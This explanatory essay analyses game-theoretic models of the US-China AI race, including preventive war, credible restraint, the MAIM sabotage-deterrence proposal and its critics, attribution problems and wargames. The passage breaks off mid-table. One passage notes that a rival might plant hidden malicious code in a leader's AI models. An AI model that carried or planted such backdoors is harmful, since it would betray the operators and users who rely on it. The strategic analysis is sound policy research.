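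Chadefaux accepts that such negotiations can be impossible or require giving up too much, for instance because the source of power also has other uses, as AI does. If a limit covers only military AI, developers may be able to use the same chips and researchers to build something just as dangerous in a nominally civilian project. A limit on all AI would deprive both sides of medicines, software and growth.

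A bargain over the shift also has to hold after it is signed. If the rising side breaks it openly and slowly, the declining side can still attack in time, and that threat helps enforce the bargain. But if the rising side can break it secretly, the declining side must again guess what its rival is doing. Both replies to Powell therefore depend on the declining side seeing the rise early enough to stop it.

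### What happens when people play the game

Some historical evidence suggests that shifts in power can lead to war. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) cites Graham Allison's study of 16 cases in which a rising power challenged a ruling one, 12 of which ended in war. But such rivals usually have several things to fight about, and 16 cases are too few to isolate the effect of the power shift.

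In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Dustin Tingley (2011) ran an experiment in which people bargained repeatedly while their bargaining strength changed. Conflict became more common when the future carried more weight. But in Dal Bó's prisoner's dilemmas, people cooperated more when another round was more likely, so the effect of a longer future depends on whether the players' strength stays the same.

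Abbink and colleagues tested other parts of the theory with 470 participants in Nanjing. Each game had up to two stages, with 10 tokens to divide in each. The rising player made an offer, and the declining player either accepted it or fought. A fight at either stage ended the game, cost each player 5 tokens and gave the winner all 20. The declining player had an 80 percent chance of winning a fight in the first stage and a 30 percent chance in the second. Only the declining player could start a fight, so fear of a surprise attack could not be a reason to fight.

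In the experiment by Abbink and colleagues, fighting at once earned the declining player 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens on average. The rising player could hand over at most 10 in the first stage, and its promises about the second stage were not binding. A declining player who cares only about the average payoff should therefore always fight. The researchers then varied the rules.

| Version | Theory predicts | How often declining players fought in stage one |
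|---|---|---|
| Original game | War | 57% |
| Smaller shift (70% chance of winning at first) | Peace | 41% |
| Rising player's promise is binding | Peace | 44% |
| Two minutes of chat before each game | War | 29% |
| Same two players for all 20 games | War | 37% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens | Peace | 27% |
| Fighting costs 1 token | War | 72% |

The rising players' behavior largely matched the theory. In the original game, they offered the declining player an average of 8.3 tokens in the first stage and less than half a token in the second, when they had the advantage. Declining players seem to have expected this drop, since the rising player's announced plan for the second stage had no effect on their decisions.

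Declining players fought much less often than predicted in the original game and much more often than predicted when peace should have been easy. Caution probably explains some of the restraint. Even when the rising player offered all 10 tokens, fighting was worth one token more on average, but it carried a 20 percent chance of losing. Some of the fighting came from offers that were too low. With binding promises, rising players needed to offer at least 11 tokens in total, but they offered less in 42 percent of games. Declining players fought in 60 percent of those games, compared with 32 percent when the offer was high enough.

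Chat reduced fighting more than binding promises did, although it plays no role in the theory. Players often used it to agree on an equal split, either 10 tokens now and none later, or 5 in each stage. Accepting a first offer of 5 required declining players to trust a stranger who would soon have an incentive to cheat them. They rejected such offers in 66 percent of cases without chat but only 31 percent with it.

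High costs also reduced fighting, but only when the rising player made a generous offer. When fighting cost 9 tokens and the rising player offered all 10 in the first stage, declining players fought just 8 percent of the time.

These results support the direction of Powell's argument but count against treating his condition as a sharp line between war and peace. They are weaker evidence about rivals who fear for their survival, because a student who lost everything in one game started the next with a fresh endowment, and average earnings in the main sessions were only about 10 US dollars.

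### What could reassure a rival about an AI lead?

If AI makes one country much stronger, that country faces the rising side's problem of getting others to believe its promise not to exploit its strength. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could make such a promise believable, since they think it may get powerful AI well before anyone else. They define restraint as a decision not to threaten other countries' survival, even with AI that would make doing so easy.

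The promise would have to come from the government, although companies build the most advanced American systems. Patell and Guest point out that the government may later buy these systems or work more closely with the companies, and that rivals may assume it already does. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently linked the company's abilities to the power of the American state. A company could therefore provoke an attack by a foreign government even if it had no military aims.

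In this model, the United States is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It first sends a costly signal of restraint. A rival state then decides whether to start a preventive conflict, which would lower each side's payoff by *c*. If the rival doesn't, the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to use it. Using it would raise the payoff of an aggressive United States by *V*ᴰ and lower the rival's by *V*ᴮ, which is greater than *c*.

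| Type of signal | When the United States pays | Can it reassure? |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | No |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | No |
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks its promise | Yes, if the penalty is at least *V*ᴰ |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Yes, if the payment is at least *V*ᴰ |

Spending money to prove good intentions fails because an aggressive state would gladly spend it too. Such a state has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive attack, since it plans to use its advantage afterwards. A signal works by making the United States worse off if it acts aggressively, so the rival no longer needs to know whether it is aggressive. This requires a penalty larger than the gain from domination. If domination is worth 100 to an aggressive United States, a penalty of 30 still leaves it a gain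 of 70.

A penalty that large is hard to arrange. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments may have no way to punish a country that dominates them. Losing money set aside today could be trivial to an economy that powerful AI has made far richer. One of the paper's more promising ideas is to keep many American AI chips in another country. The United States could use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. This would work only if the host acted before the United States could take the chips back by force.

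Patell and Guest also consider removing the option altogether, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help attack other countries. Nobody knows how to make such refusals reliable. A rival would also have to be sure that no secret data center was running a system that lacked them, and that the permitted systems hadn't invented some other technology that would work just as well for an attack.

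Intentions can change too, as leaders come and go or as power changes them. Suppose the penalty is large enough to restrain today's government, but there is a probability *p* that it becomes aggressive anyway before it gains its advantage. The rival then holds back only if

*p* ≤ *c*/*V*ᴮ.

If the rival would lose 20 from a preventive conflict and 100 from being dominated, it holds back as long as *p*, the probability that it will be dominated if it doesn't attack, is no more than 20 percent.

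That may be less demanding in practice, because in the model the United States is certain to gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest stress that a real rival would be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get it, and whether it would use it. If the rival gave each of these an independent 50 percent chance, it would put the risk of domination at 12.5 percent and hold back even without a signal. It might also expect to catch up later, in which case restraint would need to last only until then.

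The model also assumes that a preventive conflict always works, but an attack on data centers might only delay the leader. If an attack prevents domination with probability *s*, the rival attacks only when *p* is greater than *c*/(*sV*ᴮ). An attack that works half the time raises the threshold in the example from 20 to 40 percent. Restraint is therefore easier to demonstrate than in the paper's model, at least to rivals whose attacks would probably fail.

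Some signals meant to reassure a rival could alarm it instead. For example, new rules for secret weapons programs that use AI might lead the rival to think such weapons are closer than it had believed. Reassurance is probably safest as part of a broad policy that starts well before anyone believes a decisive lead is near.

### Would an AI lead be decisive at all?

Thirty years after his work on the commitment problem, Fearon questioned whether AI could shift power this far between nuclear-armed states. In his chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that countries would remain vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons even after one of them built AGI.

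According to the editors' summary of the chapter, the leader could escape retaliation only with a first strike that destroyed virtually all of its rival's weapons or with a nearly perfect defense. Both are extremely complex, and the leader couldn't realistically test either before using it. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect their controls from outside networks, or find other ways to deliver them. Even a state with a huge economic and military lead therefore couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed one.

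Nuclear weapons can change both *c* and *V*ᴮ in the condition *p* ≤ *c*/*V*ᴮ. If states can still retaliate with nuclear weapons after AGI is developed, a laggard that has them loses less by falling behind, so *V*ᴮ is smaller. If the leader has them as well, attacking it would do the attacker great harm, so *c* is larger. Both effects make a preventive war less likely. The argument doesn't apply to a company, or to a state with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally. It is also weaker for forms of domination that don't involve invasion, since a state would be unlikely to start a nuclear war over, for example, a campaign of online manipulation.

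Karl Mueller replies in the same volume that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. Fear that a rival will soon be able to launch a disarming strike could cause an attack even if such a strike is a fantasy. Miles Brundage likewise warns that a state might feel it had to strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent. In the model, *p* is the rival's estimate of the danger, so a false belief has the same effect as a true one.

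Sarah Kreps sees uncertainty about AI as the greater danger. Her chapter suggests that a faster, more transparent race might be safer because states would spend less time guessing. But in Powell's model, a rapid shift in power causes war even when states have no uncertainty. A faster race could therefore remove one cause of preventive attack while making another worse, and Kreps's suggestion would help only if uncertainty were the larger problem.

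Fearon seems to be right about what AI can do to a well-protected nuclear force, at least until someone shows how a leader could trust a strike it had never tested. The reply about beliefs is also right, but it doesn't make every kind of attack equally likely. Suppose domination would do a laggard 100 units of harm. If open war against a nuclear-armed leader would do it 90 units of harm and work half the time, the laggard wouldn't start one even if it were certain of being dominated. But a covert cyberattack on the leader's training runs might do the laggard 1 unit of harm and work one time in five. If the attack stayed hidden and didn't lead to a wider conflict, it would be worth trying once the laggard thought the chance of domination was above 5 percent.

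## Does the threat of sabotage hold back a race or start a conflict?

A laggard that thinks covert sabotage is worth trying can also warn the leader that it will try. If the leader believes the warning, it may decide that a bid for dominance isn't worth starting, which would make the sabotage unnecessary. The best-known proposal for keeping the peace between AI powers depends on such warnings working. Its critics think the threats would fail to stop a race or would start a conflict.

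### What Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) named their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. The proposal is partly a prediction that when a state is on the verge of superintelligence, its rivals will disable the project rather than wait. They will do so because the state could dominate them with a superintelligence it controlled, and one it couldn't control could destroy everyone.

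Hendrycks and colleagues believe the AI superpowers are already in this position, because frontier AI projects are fairly easy to spy on and sabotage. Burying the data centers deep underground could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and insiders and hackers could still get in. For MAIM to work, states need only a shared understanding of their situation, not a treaty.

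They cite two precedents. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program. Neither attack took place, so these cases show only that people consider such attacks. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, is closer to what they have in mind.

MAIM is also a recommendation. Unplanned sabotage could grow into a wider war, so Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear to each other how they would escalate. Their ladder runs from mild to severe:

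- spying on a rival's AI developers
- covert sabotage that slows or spoils their work
- open cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply
- physical attacks on the same targets
- wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI

A rival that knew the escalation ladder would be less likely to mistake a cyberattack for the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to build data centers far from cities, accept inspections that can distinguish an ordinary AI service from a bid for dominance, and agree not to fortify their data centers. The last proposal comes from the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each would stay vulnerable to the other. The standoff would be temporary, and the fear of sabotage would give states a reason to develop ways of verifying each other's promises.

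### What the threat has to achieve

Suppose a leader can either hold back, which is worth 60 to it, or bid for dominance. A bid is worth 100 if nobody stops it and 20 if a rival does. To stop it, the rival must see the bid in time (probability *d*), carry out its threat (*w*) and succeed in its sabotage (*s*). The leader holds back if

100 − 80*dws* ≤ 60, or *dws* ≥ 0.5.

A threat can be unreliable even when each of its three steps is fairly reliable. If *d*, *w* and *s* are each 80 percent, the rival stops the bid 51 percent of the time, which is just enough to deter the leader. If any one of them falls to 70 percent, the chance of stopping the bid drops to 45 percent and the leader bids.

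The threat also works only if holding back is rewarded. The table shows how likely sabotage must be to stop a bid, depending on the leader's other prospects.

| Situation | Chance of being stopped that deters a bid |
|---|---|
| The example above | 50% |
| A leader that holds back still has a 20 percent chance of being sabotaged by mistake, which leaves it with 20 | 60% |
| A leader that is stopped can rebuild at a cost of 10 and bid again a year later | 71% |
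| The leader fears losing control of its own AI, so a bid that nobody stops is worth only 80 | 33% |

In the third case, with a yearly discount factor of 0.9, being stopped is much less of a setback. A leader that is undecided between bidding and holding back values another attempt at 60, so being stopped leaves it with 0.9 × 60 − 10 = 44 instead of 20.

The last case suggests that sabotage threats work best on leaders who already fear the technology. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, a 2026 game-theoretic study by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, similarly concludes that a state has some reason not to cheat on an agreement if it expects to suffer in a catastrophe it might cause. But if it cheats purely to reach AGI first, only the risk of detection will deter it.

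### Could a rival see the bid in time?

*Refining MAIM* argues that the major problem with MAIM is the lack of a red line, meaning an act that triggers the threatened response. The essay comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute but gives only its author's views. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human researchers. The essay objects that this is about the latest point at which anyone could react. A developer could also approach the line so gradually that no single step seems to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing.

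An earlier line would be hard to draw. A model that is better at ordinary programming is probably also better at AI research, and its developers can't reliably predict what it will be able to do, while foreign spies know even less. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that states can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but MIRI's essay calls this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

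How much this matters depends on the speed of the recursion. Suppose a rival has a 20 percent chance of noticing the recursion in any month. If the leader needs a year to gain a decisive strategic advantage, the rival has a 93 percent chance of noticing in time. That chance falls to 49 percent if the leader needs three months and to 20 percent if it needs one. If *w* and *s* are both 80 percent, the threat deters the leader only if the recursion takes at least seven months.

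Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. In the example, years would be ample, but months might not be. They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has used one to take down the American power grid. Talks between states could make a vague line clearer over time, and mild sabotage could warn a rival that it had gone too far.

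An ambiguous red line can deter a developer, but the developer may cross it before deciding to stop. Suppose a leader can take ten steps toward superintelligence, each worth 6 units to it. It knows that its rival will respond to one of them with a strike that does 40 units of harm and cancels the gain from that step, but it thinks all ten are equally likely to be that step. The chance that the next step brings the strike is 1 in 10 at first, then 1 in 9, then 1 in 8. If no strike has come after three steps, the leader stops, because a gain of 6 doesn't justify a 1 in 7 chance of a strike. The ambiguity deters it from going further, but only after it has run a 30 percent risk of a strike. If it had known that the line was at the fourth step, it would have taken the same three steps at no risk.

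Verification may also do less to deter cheating as states come to believe that AGI is near, because less time remains to punish it. This happens in Sytsma and Moon's model, where each of two states first chooses how closely to oversee its own AI industry. Then, in every period until AGI arrives, each decides whether to comply with a deal, race openly or cheat in secret. RAND's study recommends agreeing early on consequences that would continue after AGI arrives. It also recommends that governments register computing power and audit AI facilities at home, because a state that can't see what its own companies are doing can't prove to a rival that it is complying.

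As a remedy, *Refining MAIM* proposes moving the red line to a much earlier stage, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centers. Other states can see both fairly easily. But they would then be threatening sabotage to prevent advanced AI altogether, which would delay its benefits for everyone.

### Would sabotage stop a bid or only delay it?

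Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that sabotage would be nearly as reliable as nuclear retaliation, which is almost certain to devastate its target. The victim of sabotage could rebuild its data centers, move its training elsewhere, or spread it over many sites. MIRI adds in its essay that developers monitor training closely and can restore the last good copy of a model. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

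Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer that tried to fix all these weaknesses would fall behind. They add that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence, since the threat forces a determined rival to spend money on protection instead of research. A rival that fortifies its projects and ignores repeated warnings also reveals its intentions.

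Whether a delay is enough depends on how far apart the two sides are. Wildeford and Delaney estimated in 2025 that China was only about six months behind the United States. If that were still the gap when a recursion began, a six-month delay might remove most of China's reason for fear, as long as its own work continued. Sabotage can therefore protect a close competitor without doing lasting damage to the leader. A rival five years behind would gain little from the same delay and would have to repeat the sabotage for years.

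A rival can also narrow the gap by stealing the leader's model or making it less useful. One defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, counted theft as a form of sabotage. Delaney suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China might insert hidden malicious code into American models, or claim that it had. The United States might then hesitate to rely on them for military purposes, even though its training runs had finished on time.

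### Would the threats cause attacks by mistake?

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on MAIM, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each side would watch the other's AI work obsessively, without knowing when the moment of danger had come, and could easily misread what it saw.

A nervous rival might often attack the wrong project. Suppose one AI project in ten is a bid for dominance that will succeed unless someone stops it, and the rival's spies flag 80 percent of bids and 20 percent of ordinary projects. Out of 100 projects, they will flag 8 bids and 18 ordinary projects, so a flagged project has only a 31 percent chance of being a bid. That is still above the 5 percent chance of domination at which covert sabotage became worth trying in the last section's example, so the rival would attack every flagged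 project. About seven in ten of those attacks would hit a developer that wasn't seeking dominance.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would bring. Without MAIM, states would still fear each other's projects, but would have no agreed escalation ladder or inspections to slow them down. A country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might even prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. Inspections help in the example. If they cut the share of ordinary projects that raise an alarm from 20 to 5 percent, a flagged project has a 64 percent chance of being a bid.

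This reply is convincing about the fear but less convincing about the means of attack. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend that states get better at sabotaging AI projects by cyberattack, so that they won't need missiles. If better tools made the covert sabotage in the example work half the time instead of one time in five, it would be worth trying at a 2 percent chance of domination instead of 5 percent. Each attack would do less harm than a missile strike, but states would have reason to attack more often.

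Making projects easy to sabotage therefore discourages bids and encourages attacks. In the next table, *d* = *w* = 0.8, and the rival loses 20 from an attack and 100 from domination.

| Chance that sabotage works | Does the leader bid? | Chance of domination at which the rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | No | Above 25% |
| 40% | Yes | Above 50% |

Under MAIM, states make fewer bids for dominance but face a greater risk of mistaken attacks. That may be worthwhile for two states that can inspect each other's data centers, but it becomes less so with each additional rival. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect to lose its project if any rival considers the risk unacceptable. If three rivals each have an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly disabling a harmless project, it survives only about half the time.

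*Superintelligence Strategy* also makes conflicting demands. It calls for developers to protect their models from terrorists and other rogue actors, yet it relies on rival governments being able to break in. A company's security would therefore have to be strong enough to stop criminals but too weak to stop better-funded government hackers.

### Would China attack, and would the United States back down?

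The threat must also be credible. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, assumes for simplicity that the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. He splits the argument for MAIM into three claims, each depending on the ones before it.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | 70% | Nuclear weapons might still protect China |
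| China then delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage | 60% | China may fear escalation |
| The United States then backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% | It may think China is bluffing |

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25 percent, but they are guesses, and small changes to them affect the result considerably. If each estimate were 10 points higher, the result would be 39 percent, and if each were 10 points lower, 15 percent. The second claim also counts only delays that attacks cause, so it leaves out threats that succeed without an attack. Delaney does note that the United States might choose not to race openly if it expected China to attack and expected to back down itself.

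China's willingness to attack depends heavily on what it expects the United States to do next. Suppose China thinks it has a 70 percent chance of being dominated, which it counts as a loss of 100, and sabotage would prevent this half the time. Sabotage then reduces its expected loss by 35. If China counts a war as a loss of 90, it attacks only if it thinks the chance that this starts a war is below about 39 percent.

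Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same kind of threat as evidence that vague red lines work. They may be right, but if such a threat protects the American power grid, it could also protect American data centers, and it would then deter the sabotage that MAIM depends on.

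Another obstacle is that governments now see training an AI model as normal business and a missile strike on a data center as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials come to understand the stakes, and they point out that nuclear deterrence would also have sounded absurd in 1930. They see a state that sabotages a bid for total dominance as defending itself. They also note that spying on rivals and preparing cyberattacks are already routine for intelligence agencies and military cyber units.

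Delaney agrees that China could start with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage rather than missiles. Starting small would show that China was serious and leave time to negotiate. He also thinks that a China frightened enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI, which would make it easier for the United States to slow down. If China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead, the United States would be more likely to escalate. American leaders might also find it easier to stop if they could say that their own safety concerns were the reason.

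A threat of covert sabotage is much more believable than a threat of a missile strike, but sabotage is also less likely to stop a determined leader in the race. If China threatens only what it would really do, the United States may decide it can live with the delay, but it may not believe a threat severe enough to stop the project. Escalating in stages makes the threat more believable, but it also gives the leader time to finish or to move its work somewhere safer.

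### When nobody can prove who did it

Wildeford and Delaney also object that the victim of a cyberattack may not know who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on this, because a bid for dominance fails no matter who sabotages it. They are right about bids for dominance, but a developer also wants to deter sabotage of its ordinary work, and to do that it has to know whom to punish.

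*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models several potential attackers and one defender, who sees imperfect evidence of who attacked and wants to retaliate only against the guilty party. The defender weighs this evidence together with how likely each suspect was to attack in the first place, so a country with a reputation for aggression draws suspicion away from the others.

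Suppose developer A has two rivals, B and C, and one of them has sabotaged it. The evidence points to the right culprit 70 percent of the time. A's certainty about the culprit also depends on how often each rival attacks.

| How often B and C attack | A's certainty if the evidence points to B | A's certainty if it points to C |
|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 70% | 70% |
| B three times as often as C | 88% | 44% |
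| B one and a half times as often as C | 78% | 61% |

Suppose B becomes more aggressive and attacks three times as often as C. Evidence against C then no longer shows that C is probably guilty, so A becomes less willing to retaliate against C, and C attacks more often. This moves the game toward the last row, where A is less certain of B's guilt than before. A's threat against B therefore weakens too, and B can become bolder still.

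Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky find that better information about attacks doesn't always improve deterrence. Reducing false alarms helps, but detecting more attacks that are hard to attribute can weaken deterrence, because they make the defender less sure about every suspect. Demanding too much certainty before retaliating can also weaken it.

The model shows a drawback to making MAIM's threats public. If everyone knows that China has promised to sabotage an American recursion, China becomes the obvious suspect whenever an American training run fails. Russia, a criminal group or a competing company could then interfere at less risk. Sabotage would also be easy to hide because, as Hendrycks and colleagues observe, training is unpredictable even when nobody tampers with it.

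Attribution may be slow as well as uncertain. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes seven two-hour games, played between June 2025 and April 2026, in which participants acted as American policymakers. In the scenario, China ran an influence campaign that exploited public anger about AI, then physically attacked AI infrastructure. The players struggled to decide quickly enough who was responsible and how to respond.

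### Alternatives to threatening each other's projects

As in the last section, a rival attacks when *psV* > *c*, where *p* is the chance of domination, *s* the chance that an attack prevents it, *V* the harm from domination and *c* the cost of attacking. With *p* = 0.4, *s* = 0.8, *V* = 100 and *c* = 20, *psV* is 32, so the rival attacks. Halving *p*, *s* or *V* would prevent the attack by lowering *psV* to 16. Doubling *c* to 40 would also prevent it. MAIM tries to lower *p* by discouraging bids for domination. The main alternatives to MAIM also try to change the other terms.

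Mazarr, one of the three RAND critics, proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium." The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other's progress closely and keep advancing its own, so that neither feared falling far behind. Above all, the United States would hide, disperse and protect its AI infrastructure, improve its cybersecurity, and prepare society to keep functioning through disruption. It would also keep enough means of retaliation that an attacker could not expect to go unpunished.

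He argues that nobody is likely to gain dominance in a single leap. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, and he expects discoveries to still take years to test and manufacture. He cites reports that Chinese experts also see a gradual contest. On this view, a sudden shift in power is a less pressing danger than AI systems that cause harm on their own or terrorists with AI-designed pathogens, and sabotaging a rival superpower's data centers would do little to prevent either of those.

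If Mazarr is right about the pace, *p* is low and states have little reason to attack. If he is wrong, states that promise not to attack face the commitment problem, since each would want to break its promise when it felt most threatened. Hiding and dispersing AI projects would also make sabotage less likely to succeed, but a rival that couldn't see the projects might fear them more. In the example, halving *s* would achieve nothing if *p* doubled as a result. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals could see fortification as a drastic escalation.

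David Frelinger and Karl Mueller, another of MAIM's early critics, make a second RAND proposal in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). They want the United States to put avoiding disaster ahead of winning, without trying to limit the pace of AI. It would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller compares the race to shooting the rapids, because the government has little control over its speed and can't see far ahead.

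They borrow the term "rideout" from nuclear strategy, where it meant being able to absorb an attack without having to respond at once. For AI, it means being able to fall behind for a while without facing ruin, which lowers *V*. If a state would lose 50 instead of 100 by being behind, with *s* and *c* as above, it attacks only when the chance of its rival gaining the lead exceeds 50 percent instead of 25 percent. Frelinger says the approach gains time. A state that can wait doesn't have to act on an early and possibly false alarm.

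The United States could adopt Rideout without anyone's agreement, which is an advantage. But it calms the United States more than it calms China. If the United States is ahead, the *V* that matters most is the harm China expects from American dominance, and making America more resilient doesn't reduce that harm. American protection lowers the chance that a Chinese attack would work, but by the earlier calculation it also makes an American bid for dominance harder to stop.

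Wildeford and Delaney describe a harsher option in which the United States promises massive retaliation for any sabotage, protects its data centers and hides how far its AI has advanced. This raises *c*, lowers *s* and keeps open the chance of winning outright. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM that lacks clear red lines and an agreed escalation ladder.

Better verification would help nearly everyone in this debate. A state operating under MAIM could see which projects to leave alone, and promises of restraint would be easier to believe. Delaney recommends investing in verification whether one prefers MAIM or an American race to superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could eventually inspect a rival's code and report only whether the rival was building something forbidden, without revealing trade secrets. They call this speculative, and both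 sides would have to trust the inspecting AI.

### Evidence from games with human players

Nobody has observed a MAIM crisis between two states, so researchers have asked people to act one out. RAND developed a game called Breakwater for this purpose and described it in *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (April 2026). RAND uses the game to study when competitors in the AI race turn to preventive action, including cyberattacks and military force, how beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks players will take, and what stabilizes or destabilizes the rivalry. RAND presents the results of the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses.

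An older game, Intelligence Rising, has produced some of the behavior that MAIM predicts. Its players act as governments, such as the United States and China, and as other actors in the AI race. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. In these cases, a government was willing to attack, as MAIM predicts, but the threat of an attack had not held the leader back.

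*Refining MAIM* reports a different pattern in tabletop exercises. The United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. Spying, cyberattacks and even missile strikes had not yet halted AI development in any of the games observed, though *Refining MAIM* acknowledges that the sample is limited.

Such games can't show how likely these outcomes are. The designers or referees decide how well sabotage works, so a game in which it only delays a project may simply reflect their opinion. Players know that nobody will die if they order a missile strike, and they decide in an afternoon what a government might debate for weeks. The samples are also small. If seven independent plays of a game produced no war, the true chance of war in that game could still be as high as about 35 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.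 A game can still reveal a sequence of moves that its designers had overlooked, or show that experienced officials interpret the same warning in opposite ways.

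## What do models that combine sabotage, superior weapons and shared catastrophe predict?

AI developers in the same race may face sabotage, sudden shifts in power, fear of a surprise attack, and a catastrophe that would hit every country, including those that stayed out of the race. Several recent models combine some of these dangers, but they differ on the effect of making the catastrophe worse. In one model this does not slow the race, while in another it can lead both sides to stop.

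### When repetition makes sabotage more tempting

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by RAND in June 2026, Philip Root models the United States and China in a series of games. The first is a prisoner's dilemma played once, in which both states sabotage each other even though mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that come from AGI breakthroughs. According to RAND's summary, each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. The effects of the weapons and strikes fit what earlier models found about shifts in power and surprise attacks. The effect of repeated play is more surprising, since repetition normally helps cooperation.

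An invented example shows how repeating a game can do harm. Two states play the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, with sabotage as the hostile move and δ = 0.9. Each round also has a 30 percent chance of producing a superior weapon, which gives its owner 10 points in every later round and its rival nothing. The states are equally likely to get the weapon if both cooperate or both sabotage, but a state that sabotages a cooperative rival has an 80 percent chance of getting any weapon that appears.

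Sabotaging a cooperative rival has three effects on a state's payoff:

- It gains 4 points at once, as it would in a game played once.
- It gains another 8.1 points on average from its better chance of getting the weapon.
- It loses 6.8 points on average because the rival retaliates until the weapon arrives.

The net gain from sabotage is 5.3 points, compared with 4 points in a single round. Repeating the game makes punishment possible, but it also creates future payoffs that one side can capture. If the weapon had only a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, the second effect would shrink to 2.7 points and the third would grow to 17.1, so cooperation would hold.

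Root's last game adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous AI, and misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its developers didn't intend. These risks could make cooperation on nonproliferation possible. If both states in the example suffer 2 points of expected harm in every round in which either commits sabotage, starting the sabotage lowers a state's payoff by another 5.4 points, slightly more than its net gain of 5.3.

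The added risk deters sabotage here only because each state can avoid the harm by cooperating. If a state's rival were going to commit sabotage anyway, the state would face the harm whatever it did, so the risk would give it no reason not to commit sabotage itself.

### A race that no disaster can slow

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a whole model on this last possibility. Two players compete to deploy AGI, by which Tan means a system far better than people in every economically relevant field. Other writers would call that superintelligence. The leader deploys first, at a cost of *I*. With probability π the AI is safe and produces a value of *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player *D*. Their expected payoffs are

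leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

A player deploys once leading pays more than following. The term (1 − π)*D* is the same in both payoffs, so it drops out of the comparison. The player therefore deploys when

*V* > *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)π],

and the size of the catastrophe makes no difference. But the leader comes out ahead only if its own payoff is above zero, which requires

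*V* > [*I* + (1 − π)*D*]/[(1 − *S*)π].

When *V* lies between these two thresholds, a player deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". For example, suppose AGI is worth 25, costs 10 to deploy and has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and the follower gets no share.

| Cost of a catastrophe to each player | Payoff from deploying first | Payoff if the rival deploys first | *V* needed to deploy | *V* needed to come out ahead |
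|---|---|---|---|---|
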